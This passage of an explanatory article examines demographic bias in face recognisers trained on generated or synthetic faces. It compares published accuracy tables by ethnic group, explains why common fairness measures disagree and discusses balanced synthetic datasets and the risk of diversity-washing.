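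Other enhancement tools are designed to preserve the person's identity more closely. *The Second Challenge on Real-World Face Restoration at NTIRE 2026* (2026) reports on a competition in repairing degraded face photographs, whose rules recommended FFHQ for training. Ten teams submitted valid models. The organisers used a recogniser to check that the repaired faces still showed the same people, and one team was ineligible for the final ranking afterwards. Passing this check on a whole set of test photographs wouldn't show whether the software altered one group's faces more often than another's. *Perceptual Fairness in Image Restoration* (2024) compares groups across eleven methods for enlarging face photographs.

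To measure how enhancement changes a police force's error rates, a tester would have to run the same pairs of photographs through a recogniser with and without enhancement, at the same threshold, and compare the false match and false non-match rates for each group. Neither the PULSE experiments nor the competition's identity check included this test.

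## Are recognisers trained on generated faces biased?

Recognisers trained on generated faces are biased in much the same way as those trained on photographs. They are most accurate on white faces and usually least accurate on African ones. It is less clear whether they are more biased than recognisers trained on photographs, because common measures of bias lead to opposite conclusions and the experiments changed several things at once.

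### Inventing a person

An ordinary StyleGAN generator makes a new face from each list of random numbers, but has no setting that changes the pose while keeping the same person. DiscoFaceGAN, a GAN trained on FFHQ, was built to have one. According to Vidal, Biesseck and colleagues (2025) in *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition*, its random input has five separate parts, for identity, expression, lighting, pose and everything else, such as the background. Training pushes the generator to imitate faces rendered from an adjustable 3D model, so each part controls its own attribute. A developer can keep the identity numbers fixed, draw new numbers for the rest, and label all the resulting pictures as one person.

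SynFace, a recogniser from 2021, learned from 500,000 such pictures, 50 for each of 10,000 synthetic identities. Its makers found that pictures of one identity varied too little, so they also blended identities:

α = φα₁ + (1 − φ)α₂

Here α₁ and α₂ are the identity numbers of two made-up people, and φ sets the proportions of the blend. At φ = 0.5 the new face is halfway between them. Blending made the recogniser more accurate, but Borsukiewicz and colleagues doubt that a human reviewer would think the pictures of one blended identity show the same person. They also cite a finding that systems based on DiscoFaceGAN can't produce more than 500 distinct identities. If so, many of SynFace's 10,000 people are near-copies of each other, and training pushes the network to separate faces that look the same.

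USynthFace uses the same generator but needs no identity labels. It trains on 400,000 faces, one per identity. The network learns to give similar embeddings to two versions of each picture, altered, for example, in colour or geometry.

SFace trained a version of StyleGAN on CASIA-WebFace, a recognition dataset, together with its identity labels, so the generator produces new pictures for a chosen label. It can't produce more identities than the dataset contains, and each is based on a real celebrity. The SFace recogniser also learned to imitate the embeddings of a recogniser trained on the real CASIA-WebFace photographs.

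### Who is in the generated sets

Huber and colleagues compared these three recognisers with a baseline trained on CASIA-WebFace. They first used classifiers to label the perceived ethnicity and gender of the faces in each training set.

| | CASIA-WebFace (real) | SFace | SynFace | USynthFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator learned from | – | CASIA-WebFace | FFHQ | FFHQ |
| Identities | 10,575 | 10,572 | 10,000 | 400,000 |
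| White | 80.5% | 80.2% | 71.4% | 69.6% |
| Black | 11.5% | 12.2% | 9.9% | 10.4% |
| Asian | 4.5% | 4.4% | 6.2% | 12.3% |
| Indian | 3.6% | 3.2% | 12.5% | 7.7% |
| Consistency of gender within an identity | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Consistency of ethnicity within an identity | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.82 |

SFace reproduced the ethnic mix of CASIA-WebFace almost exactly. The comparison with FFHQ is less certain because its published ethnicity percentages contain a misprint. The gender percentages for SFace also add up to more than 100, although Huber and colleagues took them as a sign that the generator had increased the share of men.

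The SynFace and USynthFace datasets come from the same generator, yet one has twice the other's share of Asian faces. The way a developer samples and blends identities can evidently also change the racial mix.

The generated sets contained far fewer older people than FFHQ. The classifier put 8.7% of FFHQ in its two oldest age classes, which start at 48, but only 1.7% of the USynthFace set and 0.9% of the SynFace set. It chose the right age class only about 60% of the time, so these shares are rough, but the drop is large. Truncation, which pulls generated faces towards the average, could cause such a loss. The experiment's age test compared pairs of photographs taken many years apart with ordinary pairs, so it didn't measure accuracy on older people.

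The last two rows of the table measure whether the pictures of one identity look like the same kind of person. Huber and colleagues calculated the share of each identity's pictures that fall in its most common category, then averaged these shares across identities. If the classifier labels 35 of an identity's 50 pictures as female and 15 as male, that identity scores 0.7. Real people score 0.95 for gender, not 1, mostly because classifiers and dataset labels are sometimes wrong. If every picture had a random gender, identities with 50 pictures would average about 0.56. SynFace scores 0.71, which is closer to this random average than to the score for real people.

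Huber and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from blending pairs of people without matching their perceived gender or ethnicity. If the partners are random, this should affect small groups most. A Black identity would have a white partner about 70% of the time and a Black partner about 10%, while a white identity would usually have a white partner, so Black identities would lose more of what distinguishes them. The published consistency scores aren't broken down by group, so this remains a guess.

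### Accuracy by group

Huber and colleagues tested the recognisers on Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW), where guessing gives 50%.

| Accuracy on RFW | Baseline (real photographs) | SFace | SynFace | USynthFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 85.52% | 80.17% | 59.75% | 60.25% |
| Asian | 84.27% | 80.93% | 67.20% | 67.67% |
| Caucasian | 92.52% | 90.15% | 70.05% | 72.40% |
| Indian | 88.03% | 84.32% | 66.00% | 69.13% |
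| Gap between best and worst group, in points | 8.25 | 9.98 | 10.30 | 12.15 |
| Skewed error ratio | 2.10 | 2.01 | 1.34 | 1.44 |

All three recognisers trained on generated faces did worst on African faces, while the baseline did worst on Asian faces. SynFace, one of the three, was less than ten points better than guessing on African faces. Its gap between Caucasian and African faces was 10.3 points, compared with 7.0 for the baseline.

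The pattern was similar for gender on another test, Balanced Faces in the Wild. The classifier found nearly equal numbers of men and women in the SynFace set, but the recogniser was still 2.6 points less accurate on women. The baseline's gap was 1.9 points, although its training set was 55% male. This fits the finding of Albiero and colleagues that equal numbers of men and women don't produce equal accuracy.

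### Why the ratio falls as the gap grows

The skewed error ratio is the highest error rate of any group divided by the lowest. The baseline was wrong on 15.73% of Asian pairs and 7.48% of Caucasian pairs, a ratio of 2.10. SynFace was wrong on 40.25% of African pairs and 29.95% of Caucasian pairs, a ratio of 1.34, so it is much fairer by this measure.

The ratio falls largely because SynFace makes many more mistakes on everyone. Adding 25 points to both of the baseline's error rates would lower its ratio to 1.25 (40.73 / 32.48) but leave the gap at 8.25 points. A program that guessed by coin toss would be wrong half the time for every group and get a perfect ratio of 1.

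The gap in points has the opposite weakness, since it shrinks as systems improve. Error rates of 0.1% and 1% differ by only 0.9 points, but one is ten times the other. Comparing how far each group's accuracy is above the 50% expected from guessing can also help. The baseline was 35.5 points above 50% on African faces and 42.5 on Caucasian faces, so the margin for African faces was 84% of the margin for Caucasian faces. For SynFace, the margins were 9.75 and 20.05 points, or 49%.

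These measures also disagree on Balanced Faces in the Wild. Compared with the baseline, SynFace had a smaller ratio between the error rates of its worst and best ethnic groups (1.32 against 2.83) and a smaller accuracy gap between them (6.7 points against 8.1). But counting only accuracy above 50%, its worst group did 77% as well as its best, slightly less than the baseline's 82%. Huber and colleagues suggest that inconsistent identities may have reduced bias. The evidence for this is weak, because a recogniser with a high error rate for everyone tends to have a small ratio and gap anyway.

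Researchers still use the ratio to compare recognisers of very different quality. *SynthFaces* prefers it to accuracy-based measures because standard tests contain mostly white faces. The paper also marks where its own model comes out fairest, but that model, from an early stage of training, averaged only 76.4% on five standard tests.

Other research has reached the same conclusion about relying on one number. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (2026) applied several common fairness measures to the same face recognition models and found that conclusions about their fairness depended on the measure. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026), a trade press article, reports a similar finding by the testing company Fime and academic partners.

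*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes two scores proposed in a NIST report, each combining the largest differences in false match and false non-match rates. The international standard for such tests, ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024, doesn't prescribe a single score. It calls for testers to report both error rates for each group, and according to Linghu and colleagues it recommends one threshold for everybody. The usual RFW test uses separate thresholds instead, so the accuracies above are weak evidence of how often these recognisers would produce false matches in use.

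### What else changed between the recognisers

SynFace's training set was derived from a different population than the baseline's, with less realistic images and less consistent identities, and SynFace also used a different loss. Any of these differences could have lowered accuracy, and some could have lowered it more for one group than for another, so SynFace's poor results on African faces can't be attributed to FFHQ having been built for another purpose.

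SFace is a closer comparison because it shares the baseline's network design, loss and source population. Replacing the real photographs with generated ones lowered accuracy by 5.35 points on African faces and 2.37 on Caucasian faces. This suggests that training on generated faces can widen the accuracy gap between ethnic groups even when the ethnic mix of the training set hardly changes.

SFace's recogniser also had help from one trained on real photographs, which probably hid some of the damage. Borsukiewicz and colleagues list 64.6% accuracy on African faces for a recogniser trained on the SFace images, compared with 80.2% for SFace's own recogniser. The two results come from different experiments, but a difference this large suggests that much of SFace's accuracy came from real photographs.

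Their figures also allow a rough test of whether the source dataset's original purpose matters. Training on GANDiffFace, a generated set whose first stage was trained on the synthesis dataset FFHQ, gave accuracies of 64.6% on African and 75.4% on Caucasian faces. Training on SFace, whose generator was trained on the recognition dataset CASIA-WebFace, gave 64.6% and 74.3%. The source dataset's purpose made little difference here.

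Both generated sets had unreliable identity labels, however, and this may have mattered most. Borsukiewicz and colleagues ran a strong recogniser on several generated sets, at the threshold where its false match and false non-match rates were equal. This rate was 34.3% for SynFace, 31.5% for GANDiffFace and 22.2% for SFace, but only 0.9% for the newer Vec2Face. A recogniser trained on a set where a third of comparisons contradict the labels is learning from very noisy data.

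### Better generators, familiar gaps

Generated sets have since become competitive with some real ones. Borsukiewicz and colleagues collected RFW results for networks of the same type trained on 15 datasets, three real and 12 generated. The next table shows six of these datasets, with the gap and ratio calculated from the published accuracies.

| Training set | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Gap, in points | Skewed error ratio |
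|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace4M (real) | 97.6% | 97.1% | 99.0% | 97.7% | 1.9 | 2.84 |
| VariFace | 93.6% | 91.8% | 95.9% | 93.3% | 4.1 | 2.00 |
| CASIA-WebFace (real) | 88.4% | 86.3% | 94.2% | 89.1% | 7.9 | 2.36 |
| Vec2Face | 84.2% | 85.4% | 90.3% | 87.5% | 6.1 | 1.63 |
| IDiff-Face | 75.2% | 79.9% | 85.2% | 80.7% | 10.0 | 1.67 |
| SynFace | 57.3% | 64.5% | 65.6% | 61.5% | 8.3 | 1.24 |

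Recognisers trained on each of the 15 sets were most accurate on Caucasian faces. Those trained on the three real sets were least accurate on Asian faces, and those trained on ten of the 12 generated sets were least accurate on African faces. The exceptions were VariFace and Digi2Real, although the paper's text mentions only VariFace.

The skewed error ratio ranks SynFace as the fairest of the 15 and WebFace4M as the least fair. But a recogniser trained on WebFace4M would serve every group far better, because it made fewer mistakes on its worst group than SynFace did on its best.

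Recognisers trained on VariFace, a generated dataset deliberately balanced across groups, were more accurate for every group than those trained on CASIA-WebFace, but VariFace isn't public. Results from different papers are only roughly comparable. For example, a recogniser trained on CASIA-WebFace scored 88.4% on African faces in this comparison and 85.5% in Huber and colleagues' experiment.

A larger gap also appeared with a generated set that beats CASIA-WebFace on average. Wu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation*, trained a generator to turn an embedding back into a face. They invent a person by using 512 random numbers as an embedding, then change the numbers slightly to get more pictures of the same person.

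Recognisers trained on a set of 12 million generated pictures averaged 94.93% accuracy on five standard tests, against 94.79% for those trained on CASIA-WebFace, a set of real photos. But recognisers trained on generated sets had larger differences in accuracy between demographic groups than those trained on real sets.

The generator learned from WebFace4M, but Wu and colleagues point out that its training needs no identity labels, so any face dataset, including FFHQ, would do in principle. The embeddings came from a recogniser trained on Glint360K, the unbalanced set of real photographs that led to the many extra false matches for African faces in the test by Bultygov and colleagues. A generator guided by such embeddings may inherit their weaknesses.

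Wu and colleagues also tested whether recognisers could tell identical twins apart. Of the recognisers trained on 11 generated sets, only one scored above 50%, at 50.15%. Those trained on the real sets CASIA-WebFace and WebFace4M scored 54.17% and 64.20%. The generators count two faces as different people only if their embeddings are far apart, so they leave out siblings and lookalikes.

A training set without lookalikes lacks the examples that teach a recogniser most. This could do the most harm for groups whose faces a network already places close together, though the twin test didn't compare groups.

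### Blurred copies of real people

Some synthetic training images show real people. In *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*, Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) shrank photographs from WebFace4M to 56 or 28 pixels across, enlarged them again and trained a small recogniser on the blurred copies to help it cope with tiny faces from surveillance cameras. Every identity label still referred to a real person, so this method avoids the muddled identities of SynFace.

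The new recognisers were more accurate on several standard tests, including tests with sharp photographs. To measure bias, Luevano and colleagues set one threshold per recogniser for all groups, so that the recogniser wrongly accepted 1% of different-person pairs on a separate test. They then counted false matches among 3,000 different-person pairs per group from RFW. The next table shows the results for sharp test images.

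| False match rate | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on sharp images | 0.74% | 0.27% | 0.07% | 0.37% | 0.37 |
| Trained on 56-pixel copies | 1.10% | 0.53% | 0.03% | 0.60% | 0.36 |
| Trained on 28-pixel copies | 1.37% | 0.60% | 0.00% | 0.80% | 0.39 |

The false match rate on African faces nearly doubled between the first and last rows, from about 22 pairs to 41, while on Caucasian faces it fell from two pairs to none. The Gini coefficient, which measures inequality between the four rates, hardly changed because the Asian and Indian rates rose too. (With four groups it can't exceed 0.75 in this study, so its values aren't directly comparable with those of Linghu and colleagues, whose scale goes up to 1.)

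On blurred test images, training on the copies sometimes reduced the Gini coefficient and sometimes raised it. The gap therefore persisted with correct identity labels and the same people in training, so muddled identities can't be its only cause.

### Using a generator without its pictures

A developer can also use what a generator has learned without training the recogniser on generated pictures. Sevastopolsky, Malkov and colleagues (2022), in *How to Boost Face Recognition with StyleGAN?*, did this in three steps:

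1. They trained a StyleGAN generator on faces without identity labels.
2. They trained a second network, called an encoder, to turn a face into numbers from which the generator could rebuild it.
3. They used most of the encoder as the starting point for a recogniser, and continued its training on BUPT-Balancedface, which has real identities.

This pre-training method needs no synthetic identities. The unlabelled faces came from news videos on YouTube, five million from mostly African channels and three million from East Asian ones. The researchers tested the recogniser on a new benchmark, RB-WebFace, and measured how many same-person pairs it accepted at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000.

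| Faces used for pre-training | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.73% | 94.31% | 89.86% | 93.82% |
| African set (5 million) | 90.20% | 96.31% | 92.62% | 95.85% |
| Asian set (3 million) | 90.61% | 96.15% | 92.91% | 95.83% |
| Both sets | 91.51% | 96.51% | 93.54% | 96.17% |
| 1% of both sets | 90.44% | 96.06% | 92.59% | 95.72% |

Pre-training on both sets helped every group, and African faces gained most. The gap between Caucasian and African faces fell from 3.1 points to 2.0. But the recogniser still missed about 1.31 times as many African pairs as Caucasian ones, the same ratio as before, because misses fell by the same proportion in both groups. The two measures again lead to different conclusions about bias.

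Sevastopolsky and colleagues conclude that a developer can adjust accuracy for particular groups by changing the mix of unlabelled faces used in pre-training. Their figures support this only weakly, since pre-training on Asian faces improved accuracy on African faces slightly more than pre-training on African faces did. Most of the gain seems to come from pre-training on many more faces of any kind.

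Adding 1.3 million generated pictures to the training set, each made by blending two people from the same group, raised accuracy on African faces to 89.07%. With six million, accuracy was 86.85%, almost the same as with none.

The last row of the table matters most for repurposing. One per cent of the two sets is about 80,000 faces, close to the 70,000 in FFHQ, and it produced more than three quarters of the gain for African faces. The experiment didn't use FFHQ, but it suggests an unlabelled dataset of that size could improve a recogniser without any synthetic identities.

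## Does generating a balanced set of faces solve the problem?

A developer who generates faces can choose how many people of each group to create, so a skewed source such as FFHQ doesn't have to lead to a skewed training set. Several teams have tried this since 2023, and their recognisers performed more evenly across groups than recognisers trained on unbalanced generated sets. But in the most closely matched comparison, a recogniser trained on the same number of real people was more accurate for every group.

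### Searching a generator for rare faces

StyleGAN2 can produce faces from many groups but rarely does so for some of them. Jain, Memon and Togelius (2023), in *Zero-shot racially balanced dataset generation using an existing biased StyleGAN2*, drew 10,000 random faces from a version trained on FFHQ. A classifier labelled more than 6,500 of them Caucasian, 171 African and 26 Indian. Collecting a thousand Black faces by drawing at random and discarding the rest took 14 hours. Their own method took 17 minutes:

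1. Draw random numbers until the classifier puts the resulting face in the target group.
2. Change the numbers slightly to get neighbouring faces.
3. Keep a neighbour if the classifier still puts it in the target group and it lies further from the starting point than the face it came from.
4. Repeat from each face kept, then start again elsewhere after a few hundred rounds, because the faces begin to look alike.

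In this way they made 50,000 identities for each of six groups: Caucasian, African, Indian, Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino Hispanic. Each identity had 45 pictures, varied in pose, expression and lighting, for a total of 13.5 million images. By then, NVIDIA had asked people not to use FFHQ to develop face recognition.

The generated pictures were too uniform in quality to train a recogniser on their own, so Jain, Memon and Togelius used them for pre-training and then continued training on real photographs from VGGFace2, an unbalanced set. The next table shows accuracy on Racial Faces in-the-Wild (RFW) for one of the two full-size generated sets. The last column is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst groups.

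| Recogniser | Pre-training | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | None | 73.8% | 74.9% | 82.5% | 79.2% | 8.7 |
| ArcFace | Generated faces | 76.0% | 76.9% | 83.1% | 80.3% | 7.2 |
| AdaFace | None | 70.2% | 75.7% | 82.5% | 78.0% | 12.3 |
| AdaFace | Generated faces | 72.5% | 77.6% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 10.3 |
| ElasticFace | None | 70.9% | 71.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% | 6.9 |
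| ElasticFace | Generated faces | 75.6% | 75.5% | 83.7% | 79.9% | 8.2 |

Recognition improved for every group, but the gap between groups narrowed in only seven of the 12 combinations of three recognisers and four versions of the generated set. When the real photographs came from the balanced BUPT-Balancedface dataset, the gap narrowed in four of 12.

The gains may not come from balance. The recognisers pre-trained on the balanced set had seen many more faces than the comparison recognisers, which had no pre-training, and Sevastopolsky and colleagues had already found that pre-training on extra faces of almost any kind helps. A fairer control would be pre-training on an equally large unbalanced set from the same generator. The baselines were also weak, which made them easier to improve. ArcFace trained on VGGFace2 scored only 82% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, where good recognisers exceed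 99%.

### Asking for each group in words

Text-to-image systems make the search unnecessary, because a developer can name the group in the prompt. Korshunov, Kotwal and colleagues built a dataset called FairFaceGen this way in 2025, for *Investigation of accuracy and bias in face recognition trained with synthetic data*. They used two generators, Flux.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5, and combined four races (white, Black, East Asian and Latino Hispanic) with two genders and seven age bands. Each generator produced 11,200 synthetic people, 200 for each of the 56 combinations. Other software then made 8 to 32 more pictures of each person.

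They trained the same network on these sets, on other generated sets and on real photographs, with about 10,000 people in each set. They also used one threshold for all groups in RFW, unlike the usual version of that test. The last column below shows the share of same-person pairs that the recogniser accepted at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 on IJB-C, a harder test that succeeded IJB-A.

| Training set | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Standard deviation | IJB-C |
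|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace42M subset (real) | 81.8% | 84.2% | 90.1% | 85.1% | 3.03 | 89.5% |
| CASIA-WebFace (real) | 87.4% | 85.1% | 92.1% | 87.6% | 2.56 | 15.9% |
| DCFace (generated, unbalanced) | 73.3% | 79.4% | 86.2% | 82.0% | 4.67 | 81.0% |
| FairFaceGen, Stable Diffusion, 24 pictures each | 78.2% | 78.5% | 81.4% | 77.7% | 1.45 | 27.0% |
| FairFaceGen, Stable Diffusion, mixed methods | 74.6% | 74.6% | 77.2% | 75.4% | 1.06 | 58.6% |
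| FairFaceGen, Flux, 24 pictures each | 76.3% | 76.8% | 79.2% | 75.1% | 1.49 | 68.8% |

The balanced sets gave the most even results, and their lower accuracy only partly explains this. Measured by accuracy above the 50% expected from guessing, the worst group did 88% as well as the best with the first FairFaceGen set in the table, 79% with the WebFace subset and 64% with DCFace. DCFace is the most useful comparison because its average accuracy is close to that of the first FairFaceGen set. Compared with DCFace, that balanced set was almost five points more accurate on African faces and almost five points less accurate on Caucasian faces.

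However, recognisers trained on faces from either balanced generator were less accurate for every group than the one trained on WebFace's real photographs. The WebFace recogniser was more accurate on its worst group (81.8%) than any FairFaceGen recogniser in the table was on its best. A Black traveller at a border gate would therefore be better off with the WebFace recogniser, even though its accuracy is less even across groups.

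Accuracy did not improve for Indian faces, which the developers tested but never generated. It was 82.0% with DCFace and 75% to 78% with FairFaceGen. The balanced set contained Latino Hispanic faces instead, which RFW doesn't test. Balancing a dataset across four categories therefore gives little assurance of accuracy for people outside them.

The IJB-C column needs to be read with caution. CASIA-WebFace, a real dataset, did very badly on it, and keeping only 20 of DCFace's 54 pictures per person cut DCFace's score from 81.0% to 0.1%, a drop that Korshunov and colleagues couldn't explain. Still, the column shows that a dataset can do well on RFW and fail on another test. Korshunov and colleagues report that there are no published results on this kind of test for VariFace, the private balanced dataset that beat CASIA-WebFace for every group in the comparison by Borsukiewicz and colleagues.

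In Science News' *Can fake faces make AI training more ethical?*, the FairFaceGen researchers blame the lower accuracy on image generators, which can produce only so many distinct people and tend to make attractive, studio-style pictures. They plan to train on generated faces first and then on real photographs of people who have consented.

Accuracy also depends on which generator produces the faces. *The Impact of Balancing Real and Synthetic Data on Accuracy and Fairness* (2024) compares recognisers trained on balanced generated sets of 5,000 identities each. On AgeDB-30, a test that uses photographs of people at different ages, accuracy was about 31% lower with one generator's set than with another's.

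### Sampling identities by label

For *SynthFaces*, published in October 2026, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues trained a small model on about 50,000 embeddings of real faces, each labeled with age, race and gender. Given a requested set of labels, the model turns random numbers into a new embedding, and another generator, Arc2Face, generates a face image from it.

The recognition test compared a recogniser trained on 500,000 generated pictures of 10,000 identities with two trained on other generated datasets. Bias was measured at a false match rate of 0.1%, as the highest false non-match rate of any racial group divided by the overall rate. A value of 1 means that no group's rate is above the overall rate.

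| | SynthFaces | HyperFace | Vec2Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on five standard tests | 76.4% | 88.4% | 93.5% |
| Worst group's ratio, average of those tests | 1.10 | 1.28 | 1.53 |
| Worst group's ratio, Balanced Faces in the Wild | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.06 |
| Accuracy gap, Balanced Faces in the Wild | 4.3 points | 6.8 points | 8.7 points |

SynthFaces comes out fairest in each comparison here, but this ratio, like the skewed error ratio, makes a poor recogniser look fair. If a recogniser misses 95% of same-person pairs overall, the ratio can't go much above 1.05. On the hardest of the five tests, the SynthFaces recogniser was 67.9% accurate and had a nearly perfect ratio of 1.003, probably because it missed almost all same-person pairs.

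The three recognisers also differed in network size or number of training images, and none of them learned from real photographs. The results are consistent with a benefit from balance, but they are weaker evidence than FairFaceGen's. Karpukhin and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to an early stage of training, so a fully trained recogniser could settle whether balance helps. They published only ratios and disparities, which do not show how many errors each group would experience.

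### Who decides that a set is balanced?

In each project, the balance depends on labels that software assigned or a prompt requested. Jain, Memon and Togelius assumed their race classifier was perfect, though they acknowledged that it isn't. Small errors matter most for the rarest groups. If the classifier wrongly labelled one in a thousand of the other faces as Indian, about ten of the 26 "Indian" faces in the random sample would be mistakes. The search would then look for more Indian faces near each mistake. Many searches would soon end because the classifier would reject the neighbouring faces, but a search would continue if the classifier mislabelled a whole region of faces.

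FairFaceGen used the words in the prompt as labels. This avoids relying on a classifier but assumes that the generator produced what the prompt requested. SynthFaces labeled the embeddings with a classifier trained on the FairFace dataset, then had several vision-language models vote on whether each face matched its requested labels. Majority voting helps with random mistakes, but not with assumptions that all the models share about what, say, a Middle Eastern woman looks like.

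Classifiers that assign group labels can be inaccurate on photographs outside their training data. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, tried to add group labels to Labeled Faces in the Wild with a classifier trained on FairFace, but gave up because the classifier was only 54% accurate.

### Do generated faces in a rare group differ enough?

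A set can have 50,000 identities for every group and still have less variety in some groups than in others. In a follow-up, *Zero-Shot Demographically Unbiased Image Generation From an Existing Biased StyleGAN*, Jain, Dholakia and colleagues (2024) expected less variety among minority faces because FFHQ has fewer examples of them. Most of their generated Middle Eastern faces were male. Either the generator had hardly learned to produce Middle Eastern women or the classifier failed to recognise them.

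The follow-up also cites an estimate that StyleGAN can produce about 1.43 million distinct identities. If these were divided among groups in the same proportions as the random sample, about 24,000 would be African and 3,700 Indian, far fewer than the 50,000 generated for each. The true division could be very different, so this is only a reason to suspect that the generated sets repeat identities.

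In the original study, Jain, Memon and Togelius used the SFace recogniser to compare generated identities with one another, and very few pairs scored as the same person. But they reported the scores for all groups together, which could hide duplicates in the smallest groups.

Other studies point to a real loss of variety:

- Rahimi, Ecabert and Marcel (2023), in *Toward responsible face datasets*, found another way to request groups from a StyleGAN trained on FFHQ. Their generated people differed less from one another than the real people in their source dataset did. They left Asian faces out of their race test because the source had too few.
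- Karpukhin and colleagues found that near-duplicates were concentrated in the combinations of race and age that were rare in their training data. Removing them and other flawed images left about 15,000 of 28,000 identities and made the set less balanced, especially by age.
- They also tested balanced prompts with Flux.2, a newer relative of FairFaceGen's generator. The prompts greatly improved the balance of the labels, but the average distance between a face and its nearest neighbour fell from 0.257 to 0.201. Their own method reached 0.751.
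- Geradts generated candidates for 18 ancestry groups and removed those too similar to someone else. This eliminated 70% of the West African candidates and 26% of the Northern European ones.

Near-copies mislead the network, as they probably did with SynFace, but removing every close pair also removes lookalikes that are useful for training. Either way, including equal numbers from each group doesn't necessarily train the network equally well on every group.

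### The recogniser inside the generator

The recogniser used to generate faces can add its own bias. FairFaceGen and SynthFaces both use Arc2Face, which generates faces from the embeddings of an existing recogniser. If that recogniser gives nearly the same embedding to two African people who look quite different, Arc2Face has little information for generating distinct faces.

A near-duplicate filter has a related problem because it uses a recogniser to judge which faces are too similar. It may discard African faces that a person could easily tell apart, and this could account for some of the 70% that Geradts removed.

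Geradts partly separated the recognisers' effect from the generator's by using the same recognisers to measure similarity among real FairFace photographs. Generated faces were more alike than real ones in every broad group, but the excess was about twice as large for non-white groups as for white ones. The recognisers alone can't explain this difference, so the generator must have contributed. A second generator produced faces that were much more alike overall than the first's, but the excess was about the same for white and non-white groups.

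### Diversity-washing

Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, warn that generated faces can make a dataset look more diverse than it is, which they call diversity-washing. A company could answer criticism of its training data by pointing to equal numbers across groups, and so make a harmful system look legitimate. Whitney and Norman also argue that synthetic data can be used to get around consent, which is a licensing and legal question.

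In Whitney and Norman's first example, one of them used a commercial tool from Synthesis AI to make test faces for an evaluation of face recognition, and asked for race at random. The tool returned equal numbers of men and women, so the set looked diverse at first, but most of the people were white, and the tool lacked variations for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women. They give no counts, and a company can change its software, so the example shows what can happen with such a tool but not how often.

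Their second example is Microsoft's FaceSynthetics, a dataset of 100,000 computer-rendered faces. Baltrušaitis, Wood and colleagues at Microsoft had described this approach earlier in *A high fidelity synthetic face framework for computer vision* (2020). They combined an adjustable 3D face model with hand-made assets and claimed "unprecedented quality and diversity" in shape, texture, expression, pose, lighting and hair, none of which is a demographic group.

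The 100,000 faces in FaceSynthetics come from 511 scans of real people, and 30 of those scans show Black men. There are even fewer scans of Black women, and of Hispanic, Arab and Indian people of either gender. Whitney and Norman write that a few faces therefore define whole racial categories. They add that little is known about how the developers chose hair and clothing, which often have cultural meaning.

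This criticism may be slightly too strong, since an adjustable face model can combine what it learned from all 511 scans, including how noses and jaws vary in general. But it has to learn whatever is particular to Black women's faces from fewer than 30 people. The dataset has nearly 200 rendered faces per scan, so a count of 100,000 greatly overstates how many people it represents.

Jain, Memon and Togelius's set is open to a similar objection. They estimate that it contains almost 50 times as many distinct African and Indian identities as FFHQ, but the generator learned what those groups look like only from the photographs in FFHQ.

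### What control makes possible

Supporters of generated data reply that it gives developers control that scraped photographs don't. Melzi, Rathgeb and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Data for the Mitigation of Demographic Biases in Face Recognition*, point out that combining real collections to balance the groups can leave one group with worse pictures than another. They generated images of 300 synthetic Asian, Black and white people, and image quality, measured automatically, was similar for all three groups.

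FairFaceGen randomised the hairstyles, glasses, lighting, backgrounds and camera types in its prompts for every group, so the recogniser couldn't learn that faces of one race usually appear in dim light. Scraped photographs can still contain patterns like this, even when the set is carefully balanced.

Melzi and colleagues also argue that equal numbers may not be the right target, since some groups may need more data than others. Their two existing recognisers did worst on Asian faces in tests, so they generated two sets for further training, one with 200 Asian people only and one with the three groups mixed. They concluded that their results support using generated data to reduce bias. This use is modest and practical because the recognisers have already learned from real photographs and the generated faces only have to correct a known weakness.

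However, developers can control only what the generator is able to produce. A developer can ask Synthesis AI's tool for more Black women, but if it can generate only a few variations, the faces will be repetitive. The replies therefore address objections about pose, lighting and numbers better than they address Whitney and Norman's.

### Generated faces as test material

Generated faces may be more immediately useful for measuring bias than for removing it. A tester can generate equal numbers of people in each group, show them in the same conditions and know which pictures are supposed to show the same person. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) describes a test with 10,200 generated faces in 48,000 pairs. People made 555,000 judgements about the faces' attributes and whether each pair showed one person, so the labels didn't depend on another recogniser. Three public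 recognisers were less accurate on Black and East Asian faces.

A test on generated faces may measure the generator's bias along with the recogniser's. Geradts, of the Netherlands Forensic Institute, published the most thorough check on this in November 2026. The study used 4,991 generated people from 18 ancestry groups, shown in passport photographs, everyday scenes, degraded security-camera stills and simulated video. Eight recognisers, including a commercial one that forensic laboratories use, made 689,484 comparisons.

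On security-camera stills and video, the recognisers confused South Asian, Southeast Asian and Afro-Caribbean people with strangers two to three times as often as average, but hardly ever did so with Europeans. On passport photographs the groups hardly differed, whereas NIST finds large gaps in good portraits. However, Geradts had removed people whose passport photographs looked too alike, which probably took out most of the pairs that could have caused false matches.

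Geradts then repeated the test on real photographs. White faces again had the lowest false match rates, at 0.17 times the average on Balanced Faces in the Wild and 0.13 times on RFW. The order of the other groups varied more between datasets. The false match rate for Black faces was below average on the first dataset (0.72 times) and well above it on the second (1.63 times). So the generated faces correctly showed that white faces have the advantage, but they are less reliable for identifying which group fares worst.

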